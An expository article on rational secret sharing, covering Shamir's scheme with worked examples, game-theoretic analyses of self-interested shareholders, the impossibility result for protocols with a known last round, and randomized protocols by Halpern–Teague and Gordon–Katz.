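# Rational secret sharing and k-resilient equilibria

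## Secret sharing and the game theory it needs

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for splitting a secret, such as a password or a signing key, among several people. In m-out-of-n secret sharing, a dealer gives each of n players one share. Any m shares determine the secret, and fewer than m reveal nothing about it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the best-known scheme.

The scheme works if enough players hand over their shares to rebuild the secret. Cryptographers traditionally assume that honest players will do so. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, dropped that assumption and studied what happens when every player is rational, meaning that a player follows the protocol only if no deviation gives a higher expected payoff. A scheme that is safe with enough honest players may fail when all of them are self-interested.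 Fixing this requires a protocol that no player can gain by breaking. Since players can also conspire, later work looks for a k-resilient equilibrium, a joint strategy in which no coalition of at most k players can make even one of its members better off by deviating.

### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a line, and three points determine a parabola. In general, m points with different x-coordinates determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most m − 1. Shamir's dealer chooses a polynomial f of degree at most m − 1, setting its constant term f(0) to the secret and drawing the other coefficients at random. Player i receives the number f(i). Any m players together know m points of f, so they can compute f and read off f(0). The dealer does all arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only remainders after division by p, where p is larger than both the secret and n. Real numbers would not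 work because there is no way to draw one with every value equally likely.

The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* has a 3-out-of-5 example with p = 11 and the secret 7. The dealer happens to draw the coefficients 1 and 4, so

f(x) = x² + 4x + 7 (mod 11).

| Player i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i² + 4i + 7 | 12 | 19 | 28 | 39 | 52 |
| Share (remainder mod 11) | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

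Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 pool their shares. Interpolation expresses f(0) as a weighted sum of the three values. Player 1's weight is the value at 0 of the polynomial that equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2 and x = 3, which is (0 − 2)(0 − 3) / ((1 − 2)(1 − 3)) = 3. The same calculation gives −3 for player 2 and 1 for player 3. So

f(0) = 3·1 − 3·8 + 1·6 = −15,

and −15 leaves the remainder 7 modulo 11. Players 2, 4 and 5 would use the weights 10/3, −5 and 8/3, get 18, and arrive at 7 as well.

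Players 1 and 2 cannot recover the secret from their shares, 1 and 8, alone. For any candidate secret s, they can use the formula above to calculate that player 3's share would have to be s − 1, modulo 11, but they have not seen that share and so cannot check it. For example, the polynomials 3x² + 9x, with secret 0, and 9x² + 2x + 1, with secret 1, both pass through their two points. For each of the eleven candidates, exactly one polynomial fits the two shares, and the dealer draws each of the 121 possible pairs of random coefficients with the same probability. The shares 1 and 8 were therefore equally likely whatever the secret was.

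Shamir concludes that two shares leave all secrets equally likely, which assumes that they were equally likely to begin with. Tompa and Woll (1988), in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters*, state more generally that the shares add nothing to what the conspirators already knew about the secret. If players 1 and 2 had reason to suspect that the secret was 7, they suspect it exactly as much as before.

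This is a much stronger property than lacking the whole secret. Cutting a 500-bit key into five 100-bit pieces also requires all five people to combine their pieces, but each person already knows a fifth of the key.

The protocols that follow also rely on the dealer being able to share the same secret again with a fresh polynomial, whose shares cannot be combined with the old ones. If reconstruction takes three shares, for example, two old shares and one new one reveal nothing about the secret.

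### Honest players and faulty ones

With 3-out-of-5 sharing, a group can lose any two shares and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals two learns nothing. More generally, the classical guarantee for m-out-of-n sharing is that if at least m players are good and pool their shares, the remaining players, at most n − m, cannot prevent recovery of the secret by refusing to share. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, split a master key this way among seven people in different parts of the world, any five of whom could restore it.

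Shamir's 1979 paper recommends the scheme for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and one of its examples is a company that needs three executives to cooperate to sign a check. But the paper's mathematics covers only what a given set of shares reveals. It doesn't model whether such people would choose to contribute their shares.

Computer scientists usually classify bad players by the kind of fault they can exhibit. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) defines a player with a crash fault as one that follows the protocol up to some moment and then stops sending and receiving messages for good. A Byzantine player may behave in any way, including ways that harm itself. In the example above, a crashed player 3 is silent, while a Byzantine player 3 might send a 6 to one person and a 9 to another. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak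 and Pease, 1982), where loyal generals carry out the agreed algorithm and traitors "may do anything they wish". A rational player fits neither description because payoffs guide everything it does.

Secure multiparty computation, which extends secret sharing from storing numbers to calculating with them, also divides players into good and bad. Each player has a private input, and together they compute a function of all the inputs while revealing only the result, as if a trusted party had collected the inputs and announced the answer. The standard example is a group of people who want to know which of them is richest without disclosing what anyone owns. Protocols for such computations are often built on secret sharing. If every player adds their share of one secret to their share of another with the same threshold, the sums are valid shares of the total, so a group can add numbers that none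 of its members has seen.

These protocols usually tolerate bad participants up to a third or a half of the group, and assume that everyone else follows the instructions exactly. Even then, the protocols cannot force anyone to enter a true input. In Halpern and Teague's example, a group computes the exclusive or of its members' private bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. A participant who lies about their bit flips the announced answer and can privately flip it back, so only that participant knows the correct answer.

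### Payoffs, equilibrium and dominance

To predict what a self-interested player will do, we represent the player's preferences with payoffs, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the player likes better. In the running example, a player gets 3 for learning the secret when players outside their coalition do not, 1 when everyone learns it, and 0 when nobody does. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs. For example, a player would prefer a certain payoff of 1 to a gamble that gives 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, because the gamble's expected payoff is 0.75.

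A player's strategy specifies an action, possibly a random one, for every situation the player might reach, given everything the player has sent, received and computed so far. "Broadcast the share in the first round" is a strategy, and so is "toss a coin and broadcast on heads". A joint strategy σ has one strategy σᵢ for each player i. σ₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone except i, and Uᵢ denotes player i's expected payoff.

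A joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching alone: for every player i and every alternative τᵢ,

Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ).

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many basic strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided players may randomise. A game may well have several, with different payoffs. Take 3-out-of-5 sharing with all five players present. It is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to broadcast their shares, since each gets 1 and a player who withholds still gets 1 because the other four shares are broadcast. It is also a Nash equilibrium for nobody to broadcast, since each gets 0 and a player who broadcasts alone still gets 0, leaving everyone else one share short. The definition considers only deviations by one player at a time. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative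 Games*, explicitly based the theory on the absence of coalitions, so a Nash equilibrium need not be stable when two players change their plans together.

Some Nash equilibria are hard to believe in. Suppose a vault opens only if two officers both turn their keys, and each gets 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays shut. Both turning is an equilibrium. So is neither turning, since one key alone does nothing. Yet an officer has no reason to leave the key unturned: turning it costs nothing and sometimes opens the vault. In the language of game theory, turning weakly dominates not turning. Formally, strategy τᵢ weakly dominates σᵢ if

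- Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ) for every σ₋ᵢ the others might play, and
- the inequality is strict for at least one such σ₋ᵢ.

A strategy with such an alternative is called weakly dominated. Eliminating weakly dominated strategies removes the equilibrium in which the vault stays shut.

Once some strategies are deleted, others can become weakly dominated in the smaller game that remains. Iterated deletion then removes those and repeats the process, as in the step-by-step definition in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023). *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) mentions the beauty contest as a game that this procedure solves. In a common version, each player names a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 67, so 67 weakly dominates every higher number. With those numbers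 gone, 45 weakly dominates everything above it. Further rounds delete every number except 1.

The result of iterated deletion can depend on the order of the deletions. In the following game, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

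Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. Deleting only Top makes Right weakly dominate Left, which leads to payoffs of 2 and 1. Deleting only Bottom makes Left weakly dominate Right, which leads to payoffs of 1 and 1. Deleting Top and Bottom together leaves the column player indifferent, so both columns survive. Halpern and Teague delete every weakly dominated strategy at each step, which they regard as the only version of iterated deletion faithful to the idea. Their results apply to that version.

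A mechanism is a game together with the joint strategy recommended to its players. In cryptographic terms, the recommended strategy is the protocol, and the game includes everything players could do instead. The simplest mechanism for rebuilding a secret has one round and recommends that each player broadcast their share, but players could also stay silent, send a false share, or send their share late. Halpern and Teague call a mechanism practical if its recommended strategy is a Nash equilibrium that survives iterated deletion. The one-round mechanism meets the first condition, because all five players broadcasting is an equilibrium, as shown above, but the second condition is a problem.

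### Late messages and false shares

A mechanism depends on what its players can see before they act. Most work on rational secret sharing assumes simultaneous broadcast, a channel on which all players send their messages for a round before seeing anyone else's, as with sealed bids opened together. This prevents rushing, which means waiting to see the others' messages in a round before sending one's own. Protocols for multiparty computation ordinarily have to tolerate rushing, so simultaneous broadcast is a strong assumption.

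Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, explain why their model needs players to broadcast simultaneously. In the 3-out-of-5 example, a player who can wait for two other shares has the three needed to recover the secret and no reason to send their own. Every player can reason this way, so they all wait and nobody broadcasts.

Players might also send false shares. Tompa and Woll showed how easily this works against Shamir's scheme. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 of the example pool their shares and player 1 cheats. Player 1 finds a polynomial A of degree at most 2 with A(0) = −1 and A(2) = A(3) = 0, which has A(1) = 7 modulo 11, and announces 1 + 7 = 8 instead of the true share 1. The others compute 3·8 − 3·8 + 6 = 6 and think the secret is 6. Player 1 has now seen the two other genuine shares and knows it is 7. To cheat this way, player 1 only needs to know who is taking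 part, not what their shares are. With exactly three shares, the others also have no extra share that could reveal the mismatch.

The usual remedy is for the dealer to sign each share digitally. Anyone can check the signature, but only the dealer can produce it, so the other players can detect and discard an altered share. (Signatures also help in the Byzantine generals problem. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the total, but with unforgeable signed messages they can do so despite any number of traitors.) Halpern and Teague have the dealer authenticate the shares, and Gordon and Katz also rely on signatures to rule out false shares. Each player then chooses only whether to send the genuine share or withhold it.

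Signatures depend on unproven assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Tompa and Woll's alternative needs no such assumptions. Their dealer evaluates the polynomial at secret random positions instead of at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each player both the position and the value. To succeed, a forger needs a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at the victim's position, which the forger can only guess. The dealer can make the chance of success as small as desired by choosing a large enough prime, even against m − 1 conspirators with unlimited computing power. But the victim learns only that someone cheated, while the cheaters have already seen the victim's genuine share and can use it to recover the secret. Neither method deals with a player who sends no share.

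## Why self-interested players keep their shares

Whether a player does better to send a signed share or to keep it depends on what the player wants. Halpern and Teague look at a run, meaning one complete play of the game, and note who knows the secret at the end. They make three assumptions about player i's payoff uᵢ:

- U1: if exactly the same players learn the secret in runs r and r′, then uᵢ(r) = uᵢ(r′).
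- U2: if player i learns the secret in r but not in r′, then uᵢ(r) > uᵢ(r′).
- U3: suppose i learns the secret in both runs or in neither. If every other player who learns it in r also learns it in r′, and at least one more learns it in r′, then uᵢ(r) > uᵢ(r′).

Under U1, players care only about who ends up knowing the secret, so keeping a promise or sending a message doesn't in itself affect their utility. Under U2, players want above all to learn the secret, and would rather everyone learn it than no one. Under U3, they also want others not to learn it, but this preference ranks two groups of learners only if one group contains the other. For example, player 1 may mind player 4 learning the secret more than players 2 and 3 both learning it. Gordon and Katz use a simpler version in which only the number of other learners counts. These preferences are still standard in the field, and *Pseudo-Equilibria*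 (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes such players as "selfish but curious".

The running example's payoffs (3 for learning alone, 1 if everyone learns, 0 if nobody does) fit these assumptions. U3 also restricts the payoffs for the remaining outcomes. A player who learns the secret along with some, but not all, of the others must get between 1 and 3. Desmedt and Slinko (2019) point out in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* that a player who doesn't learn the secret when someone else does must get less than 0. We can set this payoff to −1.

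### One player's decision

Suppose all five players in a 3-out-of-5 scheme take part in a single round of simultaneous broadcast. Player 1 cannot influence what the others send, so we only need to compare sending its share with keeping it for each possible number of other senders.

| Others who send | Player 1 stays silent | Player 1 sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody learns: 0 | Nobody learns: 0 |
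| 1 | Nobody learns: 0 | The three silent players learn: −1 |
| 2 | Player 1 and the other two silent players learn: between 1 and 3 | Everyone learns: 1 |
| 3 or 4 | Everyone learns: 1 | Everyone learns: 1 |

The same comparison works for any threshold m. If more than m − 1 others send, everyone learns the secret whatever player 1 does. If exactly m − 1 others send, player 1 can recover the secret without sending, and sending would only help those who are one share short. If fewer than m − 1 others send, player 1 cannot learn the secret either way, but sending can still help others learn it. When exactly m − 2 others send, player 1's share gives the secret to the other players who stayed silent. Gordon and Katz treat all outcomes with fewer than m − 1 other senders as ties, so they slightly understate the case for silence.

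Silence is never worse than sending and sometimes better, so it weakly dominates sending. But the advantage can be tiny. Suppose player 1 thinks that each of the four others will send with probability 0.99, independently. The chance that exactly two of them send is 6 × 0.99² × 0.01², or about 0.06%, and player 1's expected gain from silence is less than 0.0012. Even a small reward for sending would outweigh that, but U1 rules out such rewards.

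The temptation to stay silent is much greater when only three players take part. If both of the others send, player 1 gets 3 by staying silent and 1 by sending. With the same 99% confidence in each of the others, player 1 expects about 2.94 from silence and about 0.96 from sending. Universal sending is therefore not a Nash equilibrium when exactly m players take part, although it is when more than m do, as in the earlier five-player example. Universal silence is a Nash equilibrium in both cases, and Gordon and Katz consider it the more likely outcome.

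### Why a known last round defeats every protocol

Halpern and Teague prove that spreading the exchange over many rounds and punishing anyone who holds back cannot solve the problem if the players know a limit on the number of rounds. Under U1–U3, if the game is finite, no practical mechanism, meaning a Nash equilibrium that survives iterated deletion, lets even one player learn the secret. The theorem covers protocols in which players send each other private messages or the dealer issues several fresh sharings of the secret.

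The basic argument is a backward induction. Suppose the protocol has ten rounds. In round 10, a player gains nothing by giving others a share they lack, because nobody can return the favour or punish a refusal afterwards. We can therefore delete the strategies that reveal useful shares in round 10. Round 9 is now the last round in which anyone might reveal something, so the same reasoning applies to it. Repeating this back to round 1 shows that nobody ever sends anything. Halpern and Teague compare this to the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each does better by defecting. If they know how many times they will play, similar reasoning leads them to defect every time.

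The full proof is much harder than this, as a small example shows. Take a 3-out-of-3 scheme in which player 1 may broadcast only in round 1, player 2 only in round 2, and player 3 only in round 3. If players 1 and 2 both send, player 3 has all three shares and gets a payoff of 3 by staying silent, compared with 1 for sending. Player 2 can foresee this, so if player 1 has sent, player 2 stays silent, because sending would let only player 3 learn the secret and leave player 2 with −1. Player 1 can therefore expect both of the others to stay silent, so sending and not sending both give player 1 a payoff of 0, and neither dominates the other. If we delete strategies strictly from the last round backwards, the induction stops here and player 1's sending strategy survives.

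Sending does not survive if we delete every weakly dominated strategy at each step, as Halpern and Teague do. Their first step removes the strategies in which player 3 gives away a useful share, but it leaves player 2's strategy of sending after player 1. Against that strategy, player 1 gets −1 by sending and 0 by staying silent, so silence dominates. The second step then removes the sending strategies of players 1 and 2 together.

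In general, we want to delete a strategy σ that reveals a useful share at some point. We compare it with a strategy σ′ that is the same up to that point and silent from then on. Since nobody will reveal anything later, σ′ does no worse than σ. But for σ′ to dominate σ, it must have survived the earlier deletions, and there must be surviving strategies for the other players against which it does strictly better. Halpern and Teague look for strategies in which m − 2 others send at the same moment, so that one more share would complete the set for the players who stay silent. They then have to show that all of these strategies survive until σ is deleted.

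A strategy of saying nothing can itself be dominated, so it may be deleted before the proof needs it. Suppose that in a 3-out-of-3 scheme player 1 has all the shares and knows that player 3 has them too, while player 2 may have only one. Player 1 should let player 3 know that player 1 has all the shares, so that player 3 will not send player 2 anything. Halpern and Teague describe this part of the proof as "surprisingly difficult". They catalogue almost all the strategies that the procedure deletes and the step at which each is deleted, with special cases for groups of three and four. The catalogue is complete only for strategies that don't involve chance, but that is enough for the induction.

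Halpern and Teague extend the theorem to multiparty computation, where a player may care about several pieces of information, such as the result and the other players' inputs. All the standard protocols for multiparty computation had a known limit on their running time, as did all the protocols that they could find for fairly exchanging secrets. Therefore, none of these protocols is a practical mechanism for players with such preferences.

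Halpern and Teague also claimed that 2-out-of-2 sharing has no practical mechanism even without a limit on the number of rounds. Gordon and Katz showed that this was wrong, as did Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, including Halpern, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. Halpern and Teague had assumed that a player who sends a useful share must know that it is useful. Their theorem about a known limit still holds, but it does not rule out protocols in which players cannot tell which round is the last.

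### Whether iterated deletion is the right test

The theorem is convincing only if iterated deletion is a good standard for protocols. Kol and Naor argue in *Games For Exchanging Information* that it isn't, because it allows strategies that no sensible designer would recommend. Their main example is "talk once", in which a player broadcasts their share in the first round and then stays silent. If all five players in a 3-out-of-5 scheme talk once, they all learn the secret. But each would have learned it without sending anything, and a player with any doubt about the others would do better to stay silent. The same weakness ruled out sending in the one-round game.

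Kol and Naor nevertheless prove that talk once survives iterated deletion when the game has no last round. In their model, the dealer hands out fresh shares at the start of every iteration, and in each round a player either broadcasts the current share or stays silent. To see why silence does not dominate talk once, suppose the other four players behave as follows. They send nothing in round 1. If player 1 broadcasts in round 1, they all broadcast in round 2, and otherwise they stay silent forever. Against these opponents, player 1 learns the secret by talking once and never learns it by staying silent. (The threshold has to be more than 2 for this to work, because otherwise player 1's broadcast would immediately give everyone else the secret.)

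Kol and Naor call the opponents' behaviour a savior strategy because it saves "talk once" from deletion. When 2 < m < n, they construct a savior for every deterministic strategy that depends only on who has broadcast in which round. The saviors are also strategies of this kind, so they have saviors too, and the deletion procedure never removes any of these strategies, however foolish.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies only to games with a known last round. In those games, iterated deletion does eliminate the strategy "talk once". But it is a problem for positive results, because surviving iterated deletion is only weak evidence that rational players would follow a protocol without a last round.

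Kol and Naor also draw on two objections from game theory. Samuelson showed that iterated deletion does not follow from common knowledge that everyone avoids weakly dominated strategies. Stahl showed that the surviving strategies are the best responses for players who believe that strategies deleted earlier are infinitely less likely than those deleted later. It is hard to see why players would believe this. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache add, in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, that nobody had defined a version of iterated deletion for players with limited computing power, and that doing so looked hard.

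Kol and Naor propose strict equilibrium instead. A joint strategy σ is a strict equilibrium if every player who deviates alone ends up worse off:

Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ) > Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) for every player i and every τᵢ other than σᵢ.

A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse, rather than merely no better. Talk once is not strict with five players, because a player who stays silent still gets 1. A strict equilibrium also always survives iterated deletion of dominated strategies. Each player's strategy is the only best response to the others' strategies, so nothing can dominate it while those strategies remain. Since this holds for every player at every step, none of the equilibrium strategies is ever deleted.

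The margin protects the equilibrium against doubt. Suppose following a protocol pays 1, and any deviation pays at most 1/2 as long as the others follow it. Now suppose a player thinks that with probability δ the others will do something else. At worst, following the protocol then pays −1 and deviating pays 3. Following is still better if

(1 − δ) − δ > (1 − δ)/2 + 3δ,

which holds whenever δ is less than 1/9. When five players all send their shares in a single round, the margin is zero, so even a very small δ can make silence better. Fuchsbauer and colleagues turn this kind of robustness into a separate requirement. They call a protocol stable with respect to trembles if following it remains best for a player who thinks that the others might, with some small probability, do anything at all.

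Strict equilibrium needs some adjustment before it can apply to secret sharing. A player who already knows the secret loses nothing by staying in the game for another round, so no protocol could satisfy the definition literally. Kol and Naor therefore consider only strategies that quit as soon as the player learns the secret. They treat strictness as sufficient for a good protocol but not as necessary, and use weaker conditions in their own impossibility results. Fuchsbauer and colleagues find the original definition too conservative because it excludes some natural protocols that use cryptography. (Kol and Naor have a separate objection to such protocols, based on a backward induction from the time when players could break the cryptography.)

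Halpern and Teague acknowledge that their theorem depends on iterated deletion and fails for trembling-hand equilibria, in which each player's strategy remains optimal under some pattern of very rare mistakes by the others. It therefore also fails for two less demanding refinements of Nash equilibrium, sequential equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every self-contained later part of the game. A single simultaneous round has no such part, so five players who all send their shares satisfy this requirement. Their strategies do not form a trembling-hand equilibrium, because rare mistakes will occasionally leave exactly two others sending, and a player then does better by staying silent. A protocol that is a trembling-hand equilibrium would need more than one round, and Halpern and Teague don't describe one.

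Rejecting iterated deletion solves only part of the problem. When exactly m players take part, sending shares in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, so it cannot satisfy any refinement of Nash equilibrium either. Kol and Naor prove a stronger result for two players with preferences much like U1–U3. If the shares come from a finite set, the dealer plays no further part, and the players have unlimited computing power, then no protocol that gives both players the secret is a Nash equilibrium, even if it has no fixed last round.

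### Whether players mind who else learns

U3 is the most questionable of the three assumptions about preferences. Abraham and colleagues note that only the impossibility result needs it. If players want the secret but don't care who else gets it, every row of the table above becomes a tie, and sending is no longer dominated. Kol and Naor likewise call the problem trivial when nobody tries to keep others from learning. But if players prefer even slightly that others not learn the secret, silence is weakly dominant again.

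Desmedt and Slinko argue that we should look at what players can do with the secret. They treat reconstruction as one step in a larger activity that gives a group access to some good. Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if it is possible to keep people from using it. Buried treasure is both. Suppose five heirs hold shares of a map to 30 gold coins, and those who can read the map divide the coins equally. Each heir gets 6 coins if all five learn the location, but 10 if only three do. An heir who keeps quiet while exactly two others broadcast therefore gains 4 coins. (U3 is slightly stronger than this story requires. It implies that heirs who find nothing also care how many others find the treasure.)

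Desmedt and Slinko argue that many uses of secret sharing resemble free-to-air television, which is neither rivalrous nor excludable. Their examples include a city council that needs a two-thirds majority to release money for a project, and a company that splits its signing key among several executives. If the council approves a new park, members who voted against it can also use it.

In Desmedt and Slinko's model, the good is worth v to a player, and contributing a share lowers the player's payoff by c, perhaps because it takes time or carries responsibility for the decision. If enough players contribute, contributors get v − c and everyone else gets v. If too few contribute, contributors get −c and everyone else gets 0. Take a 3-out-of-5 scheme with v = 1 and c = 0.2. It is an equilibrium for players 1, 2 and 3 to contribute while the others stay out. Each contributor gets 0.8 and would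 get 0 by withdrawing, since the project would fail. Players 4 and 5 get 1 and would lose 0.2 by joining. The same is true of any other group of three, so there are ten such equilibria, plus one in which nobody contributes. They prove a general version of this result and show that these equilibria survive the deletion of weakly dominated strategies. The players need only one round and no randomness.

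The two players who stay out still free-ride, and they do better than the three who contribute. The model does not determine who contributes, so players who cannot agree on this beforehand may end up randomising. In a 2-out-of-3 scheme with v = 1 and c = 0.32, for example, it is an equilibrium for each player to contribute with probability 0.8. The chance that exactly one of the other two contributes is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the expected benefit of contributing equals its cost. The group fails to produce the good about 10% of the time.

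Desmedt and Slinko's model differs from Halpern and Teague's in how the secret is used, as well as in the players' preferences. In Halpern and Teague's game, a silent player can privately combine the broadcast shares with the one they kept. An executive who withholds a contribution to a company's signature cannot do this, because the signing system produces nothing until enough executives have contributed. Desmedt and Slinko stress that in such applications the players should use the secret without recovering it. When exactly m − 1 others contribute, a player then has a reason to contribute the last share rather than withhold it, as they would in Halpern and Teague's game, because without it nobody gets anything.

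Refusing to contribute may also be the right thing to do. Desmedt and Slinko describe a Soviet arrangement in which two of three top officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile. An official who thinks a launch would be a disaster should refuse, and the arrangement exists partly so that such refusals can stop a launch. Even within one company, the right model can depend on the task. Executives who jointly decrypt an incoming message may each want to be the only one to read it, in which case Halpern and Teague's model applies unless a trusted party combines their contributions. When they jointly sign a message, nobody gains by signing last.

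## Protocols that hide which round is the real one

The backward induction in the previous section requires a round that everyone knows is the last. Halpern and Teague avoid this by making the length of the game random. Their players repeatedly try to exchange shares, and most of these attempts, or iterations, are tests that cannot reveal the secret. A player who is due to send a share can't tell whether the iteration is real or a test. A player who withholds the share learns the secret alone if the iteration is real, but is caught if it is a test, and the others then stop for good. If tests are common enough, the risk of never learning the secret outweighs the chance of learning it alone. The threat to stop is credible because no one sending shares is a Nash equilibrium.

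Halpern and Teague begin with a simple version for 3-out-of-3 sharing. Each player tosses a fair coin and broadcasts their share if it lands heads. Everyone then has to reveal their coin. If someone tossed heads and sent nothing, the others quit. Otherwise the dealer issues fresh shares and the players try again. A player who tosses heads and withholds their share has a 1/4 chance that both others send theirs, and a 3/4 chance of ending the game with nothing. In the running example, withholding has an expected payoff of 0.75, less than the 1 that each player gets when everyone learns the secret.

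This version is flawed because exactly two coins land heads with probability 3/8. The player who tossed tails then has all three shares without having broken any rule, and has no reason to go on.

### Halpern and Teague's protocol

The full protocol removes the flaw by ensuring that the number of players who send their shares is never exactly two. The dealer gives each player a signed share, and then each iteration runs as follows.

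1. Each player privately chooses a bit, which is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise.
2. The players compute the parity of the three bits, meaning their exclusive or, without showing each other the bits.
3. A player sends their share to the other two if the parity is 1 and their own bit is 1.
4. If all three shares come out, everyone has the secret and stops. If the parity is 0 and nobody sent a share, or the parity is 1 and exactly one player did, the players ask the dealer for fresh shares and start again. Anything else means that someone cheated, and the players stop for good.

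Player 1 learns the parity with help from the other two players. Player 3 splits their bit into two random bits whose exclusive or (⊕) is the original, and sends one to player 1 and the other to player 2. Player 2 combines the bit from player 3 with their own and sends the result to player 1, who combines it with the bit player 3 sent them. Suppose players 2 and 3 both have a 1, and player 3 sends 0 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Player 2 then sends 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and player 1 computes 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. Player 1 now knows that the other two bits are equal, but not whether both are 1 or both are 0. The other players learn the parity in the same way, going around the circle.

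There are four cases, depending on how many players have a 1.

| Players with a 1 | Parity | Who sends | Probability | At α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nobody | (1 − α)³ | 0.216 |
| 1 | 1 | That player | 3α(1 − α)² | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0 | Nobody | 3α²(1 − α) | 0.288 |
| 3 | 1 | Everyone | α³ | 0.064 |

If the players follow the protocol, they all learn the secret in the same iteration.

A player is tempted to cheat only when both the parity and their own bit are 1. The other two bits must then be equal. They are both 1 with probability proportional to α², and both 0 with probability proportional to (1 − α)², so the chance that the iteration is real is

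α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

In the running example, withholding the share pays 3 if the iteration is real. If it is a test, withholding pays 0, because the others see a parity of 1 and no shares, and they quit. Following the protocol pays 1, since the secret comes out sooner or later with probability 1. Withholding is therefore worse if

3α² < α² + (1 − α)².

This simplifies to √2·α < 1 − α, or α < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. At α = 0.4, the iteration is real with probability 0.31 and withholding is worth 0.92.

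Each iteration succeeds with probability α³, so the players need 1/α³ iterations on average, or about 16 at α = 0.4. Halpern and Teague count five rounds per iteration, so the expected running time is 5/α³, or about 78 rounds. Raising α to 0.414, closer to the limit, only reduces the average to about 14 iterations.

Players can also lie while computing the parity. Sending inconsistent bits at the start has the same effect as choosing one's own bit with a different probability. This can change how soon the secret comes out, but not the probability that the other two players both have a 1. If player 1 lies when passing on a combined bit, players 2 and 3 end up with different parities, so at most one of them sends a share and player 1 cannot learn the secret.

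For larger groups with m ≥ 3, Halpern and Teague choose m players to contribute shares and divide everyone into three teams, each with at least one contributor. Each contributor sends their share to their team's leader. The three leaders then run the protocol above, each broadcasting all of their team's shares when it is time to send. Gordon and Katz point out that this creates an unwanted equilibrium in which the leaders pool the shares and keep the secret to themselves.

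### Gordon and Katz's protocol

Gordon and Katz let the dealer toss the coin instead. At the start of each iteration, the dealer issues shares of the real secret with probability β, and otherwise shares of a fake that the players can recognise once they rebuild it. The players then broadcast their shares simultaneously. They stop if they recover a possible secret, and go on to the next iteration if they recover a fake. If anyone withholds a share, the others never send another one.

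In 2-out-of-2 sharing modulo 11, the number 10 can serve as the fake if everyone knows that the secret lies between 0 and 9. To share the secret 7, the dealer might draw the line 8x + 7, which gives the players the shares 4 and 1. To share the fake, the dealer might draw 5x + 10, which gives them 4 and 9. Player 1 gets a 4 in both cases and learns nothing from it, because every share is equally likely whether the iteration is real or a test. The players can tell the two cases apart only after both have broadcast their shares, when they compute either 2·4 − 1 = 7 or 2·4 − 9 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

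If exactly m players take part, withholding a share gives a player the secret alone with probability β and nothing otherwise. In the running example, this is worth 3β, so following the protocol is better if β < 1/3. For general payoffs U⁺ for learning alone, U for everyone learning and U⁻ for nobody learning, the condition is

β < (U − U⁻) / (U⁺ − U⁻).

Gordon and Katz's players need 1/β iterations on average. At β = 0.3, that is 3.3 iterations, compared with about 16 for Halpern and Teague's protocol at α = 0.4. Both values meet the requirement that withholding succeed less than a third of the time. Halpern and Teague's protocol takes longer because any given player has to send in only 21% of iterations, whereas Gordon and Katz's players send in every one.

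The gap between the two protocols widens as learning the secret alone becomes more valuable. If it were worth 100 instead of 3, Gordon and Katz's protocol would need more than 100 iterations on average, and Halpern and Teague's would need more than 1,300. Gordon and Katz's protocol also needs no team leaders or private messages between players.

Neither protocol can have a limit on the number of iterations, however high. Suppose Gordon and Katz's players agreed to stop after a million iterations. In the last one, with β = 0.3 and exactly m players, a player would expect a payoff of 0.3 from sending and 0.9 from withholding, because there would be no later iterations to lose. Everyone would withhold, and by backward induction they would withhold in every earlier iteration too. This would happen even though players who followed the protocol would almost never come near the limit. The chance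 that the protocol is still running after ten iterations is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Gordon and Katz prove that their protocol survives iterated deletion, but this test is as weak here as in Kol and Naor's game without a last round. Deletion removes only a few obviously pointless strategies, such as continuing to broadcast after learning the secret, and permanent silence survives along with the recommended protocol.

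### Guessing the secret

A player who withholds in a test doesn't necessarily end up with nothing, because they can still guess. Suppose there are N equally likely secrets, a wrong guess costs nothing, and the other players don't guess. Withholding in Gordon and Katz's protocol is then worth 3β + 3(1 − β)/N, and the condition on β becomes

β < (N − 3) / (3(N − 1)).

With the example's ten possible secrets, β has to be below 0.26 instead of 0.33, and the players need at least 3.9 iterations on average. For a four-digit PIN, the correction is negligible. But if there are only two or three possible secrets, as with a yes-or-no answer, no β works, because a blind guess is already worth at least as much as learning the secret together.

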